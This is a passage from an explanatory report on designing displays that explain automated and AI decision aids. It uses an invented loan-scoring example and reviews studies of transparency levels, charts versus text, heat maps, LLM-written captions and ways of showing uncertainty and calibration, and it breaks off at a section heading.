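Reviews of this research differ on how strong the evidence is. According to the National Academies, a 2022 review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies found significant support for transparency as a remedy for the problems people have when they lose track of work that automation is doing. Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence too inconsistent to validate Chen and colleagues' model. Performance and trust sometimes improved as displays added levels, but the effects on situation awareness were few and weak. Researchers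 had also put the same kind of information at different levels in different displays.

Both judgments can be right, because people may generally do better with some insight into a system even if nobody can yet predict what each additional level will contribute. The experiments also nearly always added each level on top of the previous ones, so they provide little evidence about how predictions would work without reasons. Chen and colleagues suggest that combination for people in a hurry.

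### When more information makes people worse

Adding a few characters to an explanation can undo its benefit. In an experiment that both Bhaskara and the 2018 review describe, people guided a convoy with help from an agent called RoboLeader. One group saw only the agent's recommendation to change route. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. A third saw the reason and the time of the report it was based on, shown as "1 [h]".

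People who saw only the reason wrongly accepted recommendations less often than either of the other groups. People who also saw the time did not do significantly better than those who saw no reason. The time may have confused them, because fog that was an hour old might have cleared, and the display did not help anyone judge whether it had. The groups that performed worse also reported more trust in the agent.

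So the problem may have been ambiguity more than quantity. In the credit example, "File: 41 days" beside the score would be similarly unclear to the officer. "Payments made in the last 41 days are not included" is longer but easier to use.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, people also had information about both the original and the proposed route. The agent's reasons then helped little and seemed to harm the performance of people prone to complacency. Reasons may help most when people have no other way to judge the advice. An officer with the full file open may gain less from the bars than one who sees only the score.

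Showing predictions can also hurt performance. Bhaskara describes a study in which people planned routes for soldiers and a robot. They used less fuel when they could see the reasoning behind the suggested routes, but lost some of that saving when the display also showed predictions. The same did not happen with battery power, so this is weaker evidence than the convoy experiment.

#### Clear models and missed errors

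Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied a similar problem with ordinary prediction models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment. Some people could see how it calculated each price, while others saw only the result.

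People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

A clear display could mislead the loan officer in the same way. Suppose an applicant aged 19 gets 8 points for a 20-year credit history, which must belong to someone else. An officer who carefully checks that the bars add up may feel the case is settled and never look at the age. A warning that the age and credit history conflict would be more useful than a fuller explanation of the sum.

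#### Complete explanations and better mental models

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. For *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) had 17 people use a music recommender with different explanations. The explanations varied in *completeness*, or how much of the system they covered, and in *soundness*, or how accurately they described the parts they did cover. (Soundness is close to what other researchers call faithfulness.)

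More complete explanations helped people build better mental models. Completeness mattered more than soundness and made people more likely to feel the explanations were worth the effort. Very simplified explanations were not easier to use. When soundness was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

The study is small, and it doesn't really contradict the apartment experiments. The music listeners were learning how one system worked, so each detail could help them with later recommendations. The people pricing apartments had to notice something odd about one particular apartment, and studying the model took their attention away from it. Seeing the workings of a simple model still helped them predict its output, but it didn't help them catch its mistakes.

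Loan officers should get a complete account of the scoring system in training, when they are building a mental model of it. During a case, the display should draw their attention to the applicant's file and to anything in it that the system may have got wrong.

### Before, during or after the task

Miller, whom the National Academies cite, takes this idea further. People often introduce automation because operators already have too much to do. If operators must also follow the automation's reasoning at the busiest moments, they have less attention for other things, perhaps including the danger they are supposed to be watching for. On this view, they should get much of the information beforehand, in planning and training, or afterwards, in a review.

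A shared plan can replace a lot of live information. Suppose an operator and a drone's planning software are working from the same plan, in which the drone will reach a valley at ten, search it for an hour, and stay longer only if it finds a vehicle. At half past ten, the operator already knows what the drone is doing, why, and what it will do next. If it is still there at a quarter past eleven, she can infer that it has found a vehicle. The display only has to confirm that the plan is on track and report any departures. But if the link fails or the drone leaves the plan without reporting it, she may be wrong about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

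The usual reply is that users' earlier training goes out of date when a system learns. If the invented lender retrains its system and everyone now starts at 55, an officer who has memorised 50 will confidently misread every score. When a system changes continuously, there is never a good time for a new briefing, so only live information can prevent this mistake.

But many systems change only when their owner releases an update. The lender can brief its officers before the update and show the new starting score on screen until the officers are used to it. Miller's argument is therefore strongest for stable systems and overloaded operators. It is weak for the applicant, who gets no training and has plenty of time to read.

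A recent experiment supports teaching people beforehand. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect decision aid for avoiding collisions in a simplified ship simulation. When the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, people followed its advice more and performed better, though following advice more often helps only if the advice is usually good.

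Reviews after a decision come too late to change it, but they can show people what they missed. Each month, a loan officer could look back at cases where they disagreed with the system and at loans that went bad. Since some loans take years to fail, the lender would need to include old cases.

### Letting people ask for more

Another way to limit the amount is to let users choose it, so that experts can skip what they know and beginners can ask for help. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether operators in a task with uninhabited vehicles would use automation better if they could set the level of transparency themselves. More transparency made operators more accurate, but being able to choose the level did not make them more accurate than having a fixed one.

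Choosing what to view also takes attention, and people don't ask for information they don't know they need, such as the starting score in the applicant's case. Information that prevents a misreading should be visible from the start. Details that a reader can do without, such as how the lender chose the data for its system, can go behind a button.

Designers often use *progressive disclosure*, which means showing a little at first and the rest in steps, but there is little direct evidence for it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) compared it with showing everything together in a tool that lets people build models without programming. Ten people went through three explanations one after another, and ten others worked with all three at once. The explanations were a curve showing how the predictions changed with one input, a ranking of the inputs by importance,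 and an attribution for a single prediction.

The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the explanations. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding. Half the participants were experts. They were more critical than the novices of the explanations' detail and completeness, though the overall difference between experts and novices was not quite statistically significant. This fits the common advice to give experts a way to see more detail.

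Until there is better evidence, the main argument for showing information in steps is that people's attention is limited. Some readers will stop after the first step, so it must make sense alone. If the first screen showed "38" and a button marked "Why?", an applicant could take the number for an exam mark and leave. "You are 4 points short of approval" would make sense to her even if she never opened the next screen.

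### Asking for an answer first

The display can also hold back the system's answer until the person has given their own, in the hope that they will compare the two instead of just accepting the system's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two related designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Some people had to make an initial decision before they saw the AI's advice. Others had to wait for the advice or click to ask for it. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation, but they still accepted some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

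Asking the loan officer for an answer first would take more time in every case, so the lender should do it only where a mistake would be costly and the officer knows something the system doesn't. If officers had to answer first routinely, they might also learn to type "refuse" without reading the file, and the lender would gain nothing from the extra step. The lender can check for this by comparing officers' first answers with the files, particularly in cases where the system turned out to be wrong.

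### A rule for amount and timing

Designers should consider time pressure first, because it limits how much anyone can read. They can then adjust the display for the stakes and the reader's expertise.

| Time to decide | Show with the output | Provide at another time or on request |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | What the system is doing, what it expects to happen, and a warning if something is wrong | Reasons and general workings, in training and reviews |
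| Minutes | The recommendation, the main reasons in this case, and any doubt the reader can act on | General workings and known weaknesses, in training and a reference page |
| Days | The result, what it means, the reasons, and what the reader can do | Technical details, behind a link |

The middle row has the best support, from the drone and convoy experiments. The top row is a reasonable guess based on Miller's argument about attention and an untested suggestion by Chen and colleagues, so a designer should test such a display under realistic pressure before anyone depends on it.

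If a wrong decision could do serious harm and there is time, the designer should add information that helps users catch errors, and consider asking for their own answer before showing the system's. If users have only seconds, more text won't help, but the organisation can rehearse likely failures beforehand or redesign the process to give people longer. If little is at stake and nobody will have to step in, the system can work silently.

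It helps to estimate how much reading time each addition requires. If a note about uncertainty takes 20 seconds to read, the loan officer, who handles 60 files a day, would spend 20 minutes a day reading it. If lending worked like the drone task and the system were wrong once in twenty cases, the note would lead to one or two more correct decisions a day. That would probably be worth the time for mortgages but not for small overdrafts. Showing the note only for scores near the pass mark, or for files with missing records, would reduce the reading time and keep much of the benefit.

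Newcomers need the facts that apply to every case shown beside the result. Regular users can do without them, but after an update they also need to see whatever has changed. Experts may want more detail about a particular case, but warnings should still be easy for them to find, even if they have seen hundreds of similar files.

For the applicant who scored 38 and disputes a missed payment, the officer's display could first show the file and the dispute, and prompt the officer to judge whether the payment record looks reliable. It would then show the score, the three deductions or additions, and the 52 the applicant would score without the missed payments. If nobody disputed the record and the score was far above the pass mark, the officer could see the recommendation at once and move on.

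## Words, charts or pictures

The invented credit explanation consists of six numbers: the starting 50, the changes of −14, −6 and +8, the score of 38 and the pass mark of 42. The lender can put them in a sentence, a table or a chart. All three can be equally faithful and complete, but each makes some comparisons easy and leaves the applicant to work out others.

### Reading a quantity off a chart

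To read a chart, a person has to turn something visible, such as the height of a bar, back into a quantity. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, identified ten basic judgements of this kind and ranked them by how accurately people make them. Because of ties, there are six ranks:

| Rank | What the reader judges | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position along a common scale | Bars that share a baseline |
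| 2 | Position along separate, identical scales | The same chart repeated in several panels |
| 3 | Length, direction or angle | Floating segments of a divided bar, slopes of a line, slices of a pie |
| 4 | Area | Circles sized by value |
| 5 | Volume or curvature | Three-dimensional charts |
| 6 | Shading or colour saturation | Shaded maps, heat maps |

In their experiments, people's errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they judged lengths as when they judged positions, and about twice as large when they judged the angles of a pie chart. In a later experiment by the same researchers, *An experiment in graphical perception*, people again judged position most accurately, followed by length, then angle and slope, then area. Accuracy also depended on how far apart the compared objects were.

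The ranking of length above area and volume rests partly on a power law from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. If something has the actual size a, people perceive the size

p = k × a^α

where k and α are constants for that kind of judgement. People see proportions correctly only if α is 1. Suppose it is 0.7 for areas, and the lender draws the two deductions as circles with areas of 14 and 6. The true ratio is 2.3, but the applicant perceives (14 ÷ 6)^0.7, or about 1.8. She underestimates how much more the missed payments cost her, although the lender drew both circles correctly.

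A chart is useful because people can see a pattern in it. Cleveland and McGill agreed that a table is better for exact numbers, and they did not think conveying those was a chart's main purpose. For example, when the curve for the applicant's card use is drawn as a line, she can see that it is flat up to half her limit, drops once, and is flat again. In a table with twenty rows, she would have to compare each score with the next to find the drop.

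A chart can also leave out the most important quantity. Cleveland and McGill discuss a chart by William Playfair that shows England's exports to the East Indies as one curve and its imports as another. Readers can follow each curve by its position, but to see the trade balance they have to judge the vertical distance between the two. If the lender wants to show how an applicant's shortfall has changed over a year, it should plot the shortfall itself.

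Hue is not in the ranking because colours such as red and green have no natural order from small to large, so it is better for categories. The lender can use one colour for entries that lowered the score and another for entries that raised it, as long as it keeps the plus and minus signs for readers who can't tell the colours apart. Darker shades for larger deductions would be a poor substitute for longer bars.

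### Finding and combining information

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) compares texts and diagrams that contain the same information. Text is sequential, so a reader comparing two numbers, for example, may have to search for each and remember the first while looking for the second. A diagram organises information by location, so facts that belong together can be placed side by side. Diagrams also typically show things that a text only implies and that its reader would have to work out, sometimes with great effort.

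Suppose the lender prints the score on the first page of its letter and the pass mark in the small print on the third. The applicant has to find both, realise they are related, and subtract. If the lender marks both on one scale, she can see the gap. But Larkin and Simon warn that a diagram may not group the facts its readers need, and that the inferences it makes easy may be useless for the task. They think this is part of why some diagrams don't help.

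Under the *proximity compatibility principle*, which the psychologists Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell developed, a display should put two pieces of information close together if people must mentally combine them for a task. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a review for the US Army, points out that a shared colour, a connecting line or an arrangement into a single pattern can serve the same purpose as physical closeness. By the same principle, information that people need to read separately is better kept apart, because nearby items can distract them.

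A designer can therefore work out the layout from the list of questions. To answer "How far was I from approval?", an applicant needs the score and the pass mark, so they belong together. To answer "Would the recommendation change without the disputed payment?", an officer needs the dispute, the −14 and the pass mark, so the officer's screen should connect all three. The appeal deadline can be shown separately because it doesn't have to be combined with these numbers.

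### Drawing the rules of the work

In *ecological interface design*, which Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed for complex technical systems, the designer first works out the constraints that govern the work and then draws them, so that people can see when something violates them. For example, liquid that flows into a tank must either flow out or raise the level. If a display shows equal flows in and out beside a falling level, the operator can see there is a leak or a faulty sensor, even if nobody programmed an alarm for it.

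Cha and colleagues describe a display of this kind for a petrochemical process, which grouped information by physical equipment, function and task. Operators who used it diagnosed faults better and scored higher on performance than those who used the existing display. However, ecological design changes which information people get as well as how it looks, so the visual form may not explain all of the improvement.

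Lending has few rules as strict as the conservation of mass, but nobody's credit history can be longer than their life. If a file gives a 19-year-old a 20-year credit history, the display could draw her life and her credit history as two bars on the same timeline, both ending today. The history bar would stick out by a year on the left, so a loan officer could see the error without doing any arithmetic or suspecting a problem beforehand.

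This works only for rules that the designer knows and has thought to draw. It is therefore better for revealing impossible records than bad reasoning inside a neural network, where it may be that nobody knows what a normal pattern looks like.

### One explanation in three forms

The lender could write the credit explanation in two sentences: "You started with 50 points, lost 14 for missed payments and 6 for high card use, and gained 8 for your long credit history. Your score is 38, 4 points short of approval."

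It could also rank the entries by the size of their effect:

| Entry in your file | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | −14 |
| Long credit history | +8 |
| High card use | −6 |

Or it could draw a bar chart that begins at the baseline of 50, with each bar starting where the previous one ended:

```
                    30        40        50
Start                                   |    50
Missed payments           <=============    -14
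High card use       <=====                   -6
Long history        =======>                 +8
Your score                  |                38
Pass mark                       |            42
```

Nobody has tested these three versions, but the research on perception suggests how each would help or mislead.

The applicant will understand her result fastest from the sentences, because the writer has already done the subtraction. But the words "started" and "lost" may make her think she once had a score of 50 that then fell, when the system actually adds up all the entries at once. Sentences also become harder to search as a file grows. With 12 entries instead of three, she would have to reread them to find the largest.

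The table is the quickest way to find out which entry counted most, and it gives the exact amounts. If she misreads it, she will probably treat the ranking as a list of priorities. She might start with the missed payments, which she can't undo, and ignore card use because it comes last, even though it is the entry that could get her approved. The table also leaves out the starting 50, so it doesn't correct her belief that everyone starts at 100.

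The chart is the quickest way to see how 50 became 38 and whether one change would be enough. The bar for card use is longer than the gap between her score and the pass mark, so removing it would bring her score above the pass mark. She can see this without calculating it, which is the kind of inference Larkin and Simon had in mind.

But the order of the bars is arbitrary, and it can mislead her. The bar for missed payments crosses the pass mark, so it looks as if missed payments alone caused the rejection and card use made no difference. If the lender puts credit history first, the running total rises from 50 to 58, falls to 44 after missed payments, and ends at 38 after card use. Now the bar for card use crosses the pass mark and card use seems to be the cause, though both charts are faithful.

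The bars also float, so the applicant has to compare their lengths. The three bars in the lender's original display shared a baseline at zero, which made their sizes easier to compare but didn't show how they led to the score. No single chart is best for both purposes. The letter would probably work best with a sentence giving the shortfall and the change that would remove it, followed by the chart.

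### Text against graphics

A chart is quick to read only for someone who knows what its parts stand for. This may explain why text has often done better in experiments with the public.

In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025) showed 293 people screens from two invented phone apps. In one scenario, people were looking after a friend's lemon tree and used a weather forecast to decide whether to leave it outside overnight. In the other, a sleep tracker recommended getting up half an hour earlier. One group saw only the forecast or recommendation. A second also saw a short written explanation, such as how many degrees off the forecast might be. A third saw similar information as graphics, such as a shaded band around the forecast temperature.

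The researchers tested understanding by asking people to choose the best of four descriptions of how each app worked. The reported averages imply that people chose correctly about 82 percent of the time with text, 69 percent with graphics and 58 percent with neither. Text did significantly better than graphics, but the difference between graphics and no explanation was not statistically significant. People also felt they understood more with text than with graphics, and were more satisfied with the text. The researchers had predicted that people would prefer the graphics.

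How well people felt they understood correlated only weakly (0.13) with how well they understood when tested. Text explanations clearly improved people's answers, but neither kind of explanation made them feel they understood significantly more than people who got none.

The result doesn't show that text is always better. The test was in words, which may have helped people who had just read a sentence about how the app worked. Most participants were students, and none used a real app. The gap in perceived understanding was larger for the weather app, whose shaded band takes some skill to interpret, than for the sleep app, whose graphs had smiley faces.

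Expertise matters too. In a 2021 experiment, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert gave experts and lay people visual and written explanations of a model's predictions. Lay people preferred the visual ones but did significantly worse with them. Combining the two forms then improved understanding over the visual version, especially among lay people, without making the explanations harder to use. Hein and colleagues cite another study in which people understood a written explanation better but liked it less. A lender that chooses a version by asking applicants which they like may therefore choose the one they understand less well.

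They also cite research in which people first used text to get a general understanding of a subject, then turned to graphics when they needed something specific. This order suits the credit example. The applicant can first read that everyone starts at 50 and that the pass mark is 42, then easily compare the numbers on the chart.

### Static and interactive displays

A static chart shows only what its designer expected readers to ask about. With an interactive chart, the applicant could move a slider for card use and see her score jump from 38 to 44 at half her limit. Chromik's dissertation treats the ability to ask follow-up questions as a requirement for explaining systems to people without technical training. This idea goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s.

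In 2019, Cheng and colleagues compared static and interactive explanations of an algorithm for university admissions. People who could change an applicant's details and see the result understood the algorithm better but took longer. Showing people the algorithm's inner workings also improved their understanding. Neither the type of explanation nor how well people understood the algorithm affected their trust in its decisions.

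The extra time matters little to the applicant, who has days to decide, but a lot to an officer with 60 files to read. Interaction also depends on what people think to try. If an applicant moves the slider from 90 to 60 percent of her limit, sees no change and stops, she will conclude that card use doesn't matter. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) makes the same point about chatbots that answer questions about a model, which have improved people's performance on tasks but assume that users know what to ask.

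The lender can prevent this by combining the two. A static mark at half the limit, labelled "+6 points from here", would show her where to move the slider. She could then use the slider for questions the lender can't anticipate, such as what would happen if she also missed another payment.

### Heat maps over images

Heat maps are saliency maps drawn in colour. Cleveland and McGill rank colour saturation among the least accurate ways to show a quantity. Heat maps are much better at showing location than quantity, because they lie directly over the image and readers don't have to match a list of regions to it.

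How useful heat maps are depends on the task. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photo. For each photo, they could study 12 similar ones: six in which the network had found the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had reported an animal that wasn't there. People who also saw heat maps on these examples predicted correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for the others. Each question had two possible answers, so neither group did much better than guessing.

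The maps did help people notice some of the features the network responded to. In the paper's example, a map of a train photo highlighted the rails. This suggests the network had learned to recognise trains partly by their rails, which may explain why it wrongly identified a train in another picture with similar lines. But the highlighting doesn't show whether the rails' shape, colour or contrast with the ground mattered, or how many rails the network needs to identify a train. People need to know this to predict its answer for a new photo.

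Heat maps have done much better at directing people's attention. Truss and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which factory workers used an AI system to inspect circuit boards. With heat maps, the workers' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and sound boards, rose from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. The share of defects they caught rose from 82 to 93 percent, without slowing them down. Heat maps also helped in a medical imaging task.

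The inspectors needed to know where to look, not to predict the system's behaviour. They could then judge for themselves whether a component was missing or crooked. Heat maps are therefore a good choice for showing readers where to look when they can check the answer, but a weak choice for explaining how a system works in general.

According to Truss and colleagues, Spitzer and colleagues found in 2026 that written explanations from language models made radiologists' diagnoses more accurate than they were without such help. Step-by-step explanations also led to better performance than the models' standard output, so the benefit did not come only from seeing an answer. These results don't show whether a heat map would have helped more, or whether radiologists would do best with both.

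Highlighting can also persuade people without informing them. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, described by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people tried to spot fake reviews with a model's help. Highlighted words increased their trust in the model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. A designer can check for this effect by showing some test users an uninformative version, such as a heat map from a different image.

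### Charts with text from a language model

Explanation charts are hard to read and text often helps, so an obvious idea is to have a language model write the text. In August 2026, Truss and colleagues tested this with 128 people and seven displays, including a chart of what mattered in credit decisions, a SHAP chart and a heat map of a circuit board. Everyone rated each display twice, once with only a basic description of the task and once with a longer text by GPT-5.6 Sol. Half saw the versions with the longer text first.

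The generated texts raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose for all seven displays, and most for the heat map. It rose more among people who seldom used explanation tools.

The study measured understanding only by asking people to rate the statement "I understand how the model works" for each display. It never tested their understanding, so it doesn't show that they understood the systems better. In the app experiment, answers to a very similar question were almost unrelated to whether people could pick the right description. Chromik found a similar mismatch in the loan-default experiment.

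Reading times are another reason for doubt. The median time spent on a page, including entering ratings, rose by only 1.4 seconds when the generated text was present. The text for the circuit board was about 200 words long, which takes most people most of a minute to read. Yet the median time on that page fell from 16.0 to 14.8 seconds, while perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points, more than for any other display. Most people can't have read the whole text, so its mere presence may have reassured some of them.

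In an earlier round of the study, however, 63 other people rated the same displays in 2025 with texts by an older model, GPT-4o. Their median time per page rose from 21 to 41 seconds, and their perceived understanding rose by 0.43 points. They probably did read much of the text, and some may have learned from it. But without a test, there is no way to tell who learned something and who only felt that they had.

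The increase in trust is less certain than the increase in perceived understanding. People who rate the same chart with and without an explanation can easily guess that the explanation is supposed to help. To avoid this problem, the researchers also compared only each person's first seven ratings, made before anyone had seen both versions. Perceived understanding was still 0.35 points higher with the explanation, but trust was only 0.10 points higher, which could easily be chance. This comparison used half the data, though, and was much less precise.

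Three of the seven texts also quoted performance figures from earlier studies. The circuit board text, for example, reported how much heat maps had helped inspectors. A reader could reasonably trust a system more after learning that it works, without understanding it any better. But the figures can't explain the whole effect, because trust still rose by 0.22 points when the researchers left those three displays out.

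The researchers found that people whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust, and that this link could statistically account for nearly all the increase in trust. They acknowledge that this could be because the texts helped people understand the charts or because fluent writing made the systems seem more credible. Even real understanding would not always justify more trust, because someone who understands a bad model should trust it less.

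The study also can't show that words are better than charts. The texts contained advice on how to read each chart, an interpretation of the particular case and a practical conclusion. The chart alone provided none of these, so in Larkin and Simon's terms the two versions did not hold the same information. A well-labelled chart with the same additions might have done as well.

A generated caption can also misrepresent the chart, which may itself misrepresent the system. Truss and colleagues cite research in which incorrect explanations led people to adopt faulty reasoning that persisted after they stopped working with the AI, even when the AI's advice had been right. If the lender has a language model write its letters, the lender should give it the exact points and rules, then check every number and condition in the result. For example, "Paying down your card will gradually raise your score"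 seems to match the bars at a glance, but it is wrong because the applicant gets all six points at once.

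## Showing how sure the system is

The applicant's score of 38 is only a sum of points, and it doesn't show how often people with that score repay. But because lenders deal in risk, the applicant who took it for an exam mark could also take it for a 38 percent chance of repaying the loan, or of winning an appeal. A new loan officer could make the same mistake.

The lender has to work out the chance of repayment at each score from its records. Suppose it once lent to people at every score, and 80 of the 100 borrowers who scored between 36 and 40 repaid in full. A score of 38 then goes with about an 80 percent chance of repayment. The lender may still be right to refuse the loan, since one default can wipe out the profit from several good loans. But an officer who reads 38 as a 38 percent chance of repayment will expect a default from an applicant who would probably repay.

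### Unsure about what?

Mica Endsley and Debra Jones distinguish four kinds of uncertainty, which the National Academies match to the levels of situation awareness. In the credit example, they are:

- *Data*: Is the file complete, current and correct? The applicant disputes one of the missed payments.
- *Classification*: Did the system sort the data properly? A payment that arrived two days late may not belong under "missed payments".
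- *Projection*: Will she repay over the next three years?
- *Decision*: Will refusing her bring the result the lender wants, or would a smaller loan do better?

"Confidence: 80%" could refer to any of these, and they call for different responses. The officer can resolve the first with a phone call and the second by reading the file, but nobody can resolve the third in advance. A display that names the source of the doubt, such as the fog in the drone experiment, gives the reader something to check.

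Adding up the applicant's score of 38 involves no uncertainty, but the score can still be a poor guide to whether they will repay.

### Calibration

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 cases it marks as 80 percent sure, about 80 should be right. Chance alone could easily make the number 74 or 86, so 100 cases are enough to reveal a large calibration error but not a small one.

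Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the *expected calibration error*. They group cases by stated confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |cₘ − aₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in group m, N is the total number of cases, cₘ is the group's average confidence and aₘ is the share the system got right. Suppose a system is 80 percent confident in each of 100 cases and gets 70 right, and is 60 percent confident in each of another 300 and gets 180 right. The second group is perfectly calibrated, so the error is (100 ÷ 400) × 0.10 = 0.025. This is small, even though the system is ten points too confident in the cases where an officer is most likely to trust it. The error is also the same whether the system is too confident or not confident enough.

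Good calibration isn't enough either. If 80 percent of all applicants repay, a system that marks every applicant as 80 percent likely to repay is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. *Discrimination* measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

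### Choosing a format

Even a well-calibrated number can mislead if the reader doesn't know what it counts. The lender could express the same forecast in several ways:

| Format | In the credit example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% chance of repayment" | Doesn't show what the 80% is a share of |
| Natural frequency (a count of cases) | "Of 100 borrowers with scores like this, about 80 repaid in full" | Past borrowers may differ from this one |
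| Words | "Likely to repay" | Readers attach different numbers to "likely" |
| Range | "Between 72 and 88 of 100 would repay" | Readers may not know how often the truth falls outside |
| Set of possible answers | "Will repay on time, or late but in full" | A long set is hard to act on |
| Dot plot | 100 dots, of which 20 are marked as defaults | Takes up space |

#### Percentages and counts

Weather forecasts show the weakness of percentages most clearly. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities in autumn 2002 what the forecast in the title means. The options were rain in 30 percent of the region, rain for 30 percent of the time, and rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean.

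About two-thirds of people in New York chose the correct meaning of a 30 percent chance of rain, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. People in those four cities most often chose "30 percent of the time", and most often picked the correct meaning as the *least* appropriate. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

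Familiarity with the forecasts helped little. Newspapers and broadcasters had given such percentages since 1965 in New York and since 1975 in Amsterdam, while those in Athens didn't use them, but across the five cities longer use did not go with better understanding. People who had lived with the forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose correctly (a correlation of 0.2). Seven years later, the psychologist Susan Joslyn was still finding that many people took a 20 percent chance of rain to mean rain over 20 percent of the area or for 20 percent of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

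Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist had not stated the *reference class*, the set of cases that the percentage is a share of. When he instead told patients that three to five of every ten patients have such a problem, they seemed less anxious. This is one doctor's experience and not an experiment, but it shows how a count can supply the reference class that a percentage leaves out.

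Misreading a forecast doesn't always change what people do. People who understood the forecast said, on average, that they would take an umbrella on an hour-long errand if the chance of rain was at least 56 percent. The average was 54 percent among those who thought the forecast gave the share of time it would rain, and 51 percent among those who thought it gave the share of the area that would get rain. A misreading could matter more in credit decisions. A reader who takes "80% chance of repayment" to mean that the applicant will repay 80 percent of the money believes that the lender is certain to lose the rest. The wording "About 80 of 100 borrowers repaid in full" rules out that interpretation.

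#### Ranges and sets

A single number can suggest more certainty than the forecaster has. Joslyn's example is a forecast high of 53 degrees, which may be the middle of a range from 49 to 56. Giving the range shows the uncertainty better, but a reader also needs to know whether the temperature falls outside it one day in ten or one day in three.

When the answer is a category, the system can list every answer it can't rule out. Software that reads skin photos might return "eczema or psoriasis" for one patient and only "eczema" for another, so the length of the list shows how unsure it is. A method called conformal prediction can make such lists contain the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases, as long as new cases resemble those used to set it up. That figure is an average, so the lists may contain the right answer less often for a rare disease. When there are only two possible outcomes,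 such as whether someone repays a loan, a list containing both means only that the system doesn't know.

#### Dot plots

A dot plot works well for quantities that could take many values, such as when a bus will arrive. Each dot stands for one equally likely arrival time. If 2 of 20 dots fall before a passenger can reach the stop, she has a 2 in 20 chance of missing the bus. Counting dots is easier than judging the area under a curve.

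Fernandes, Walls and colleagues tested quantile dotplots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). People decided when to catch a bus and earned more for better decisions. With 50-dot plots, their decisions averaged 97 percent of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than without uncertainty information. Curves showing the chance that the bus would have arrived by each minute did nearly as well, and both did better than written statements of the odds.

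Dot plots suit the bus task well because people had to weigh an early arrival against a late one. For the loan officer, 20 marked dots out of 100 add little to the sentence "80 of 100 repaid". A dot plot would be more useful for showing how much of their loans different borrowers had repaid by the end.

#### The cost in time

Showing confidence also changes how long people take to decide. The National Academies cite a 1990 study by Selcon of systems that attached a confidence level to each of several recommendations. People took longer to decide when the levels were high, perhaps because it is harder to choose among several strong options. In 1994, Endsley and Kiris found that the way a system conveyed its confidence significantly affected decision time. A lender comparing two formats should therefore time its officers as well as count their mistakes.

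### What language models know and what readers think they know

Suppose the invented lender also gives its officers a language-model assistant that answers questions about the lending rules. The answers are fluent, and the officers have to guess from the wording how likely each one is to be right.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people judge whether a model's answer is likely to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. For multiple-choice questions, they took a model's confidence from the probability it gave to each answer letter. For short-answer trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations, without these probabilities, and estimated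 how likely each answer was to be right.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with discrimination scores between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, little better than guessing. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. People used to easier questions would expect better, so the overestimate might be smaller in everyday use. The choice of questions does not explain the poor discrimination as easily, because discrimination depends on which answers people trusted rather than how many.

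#### Wording and length

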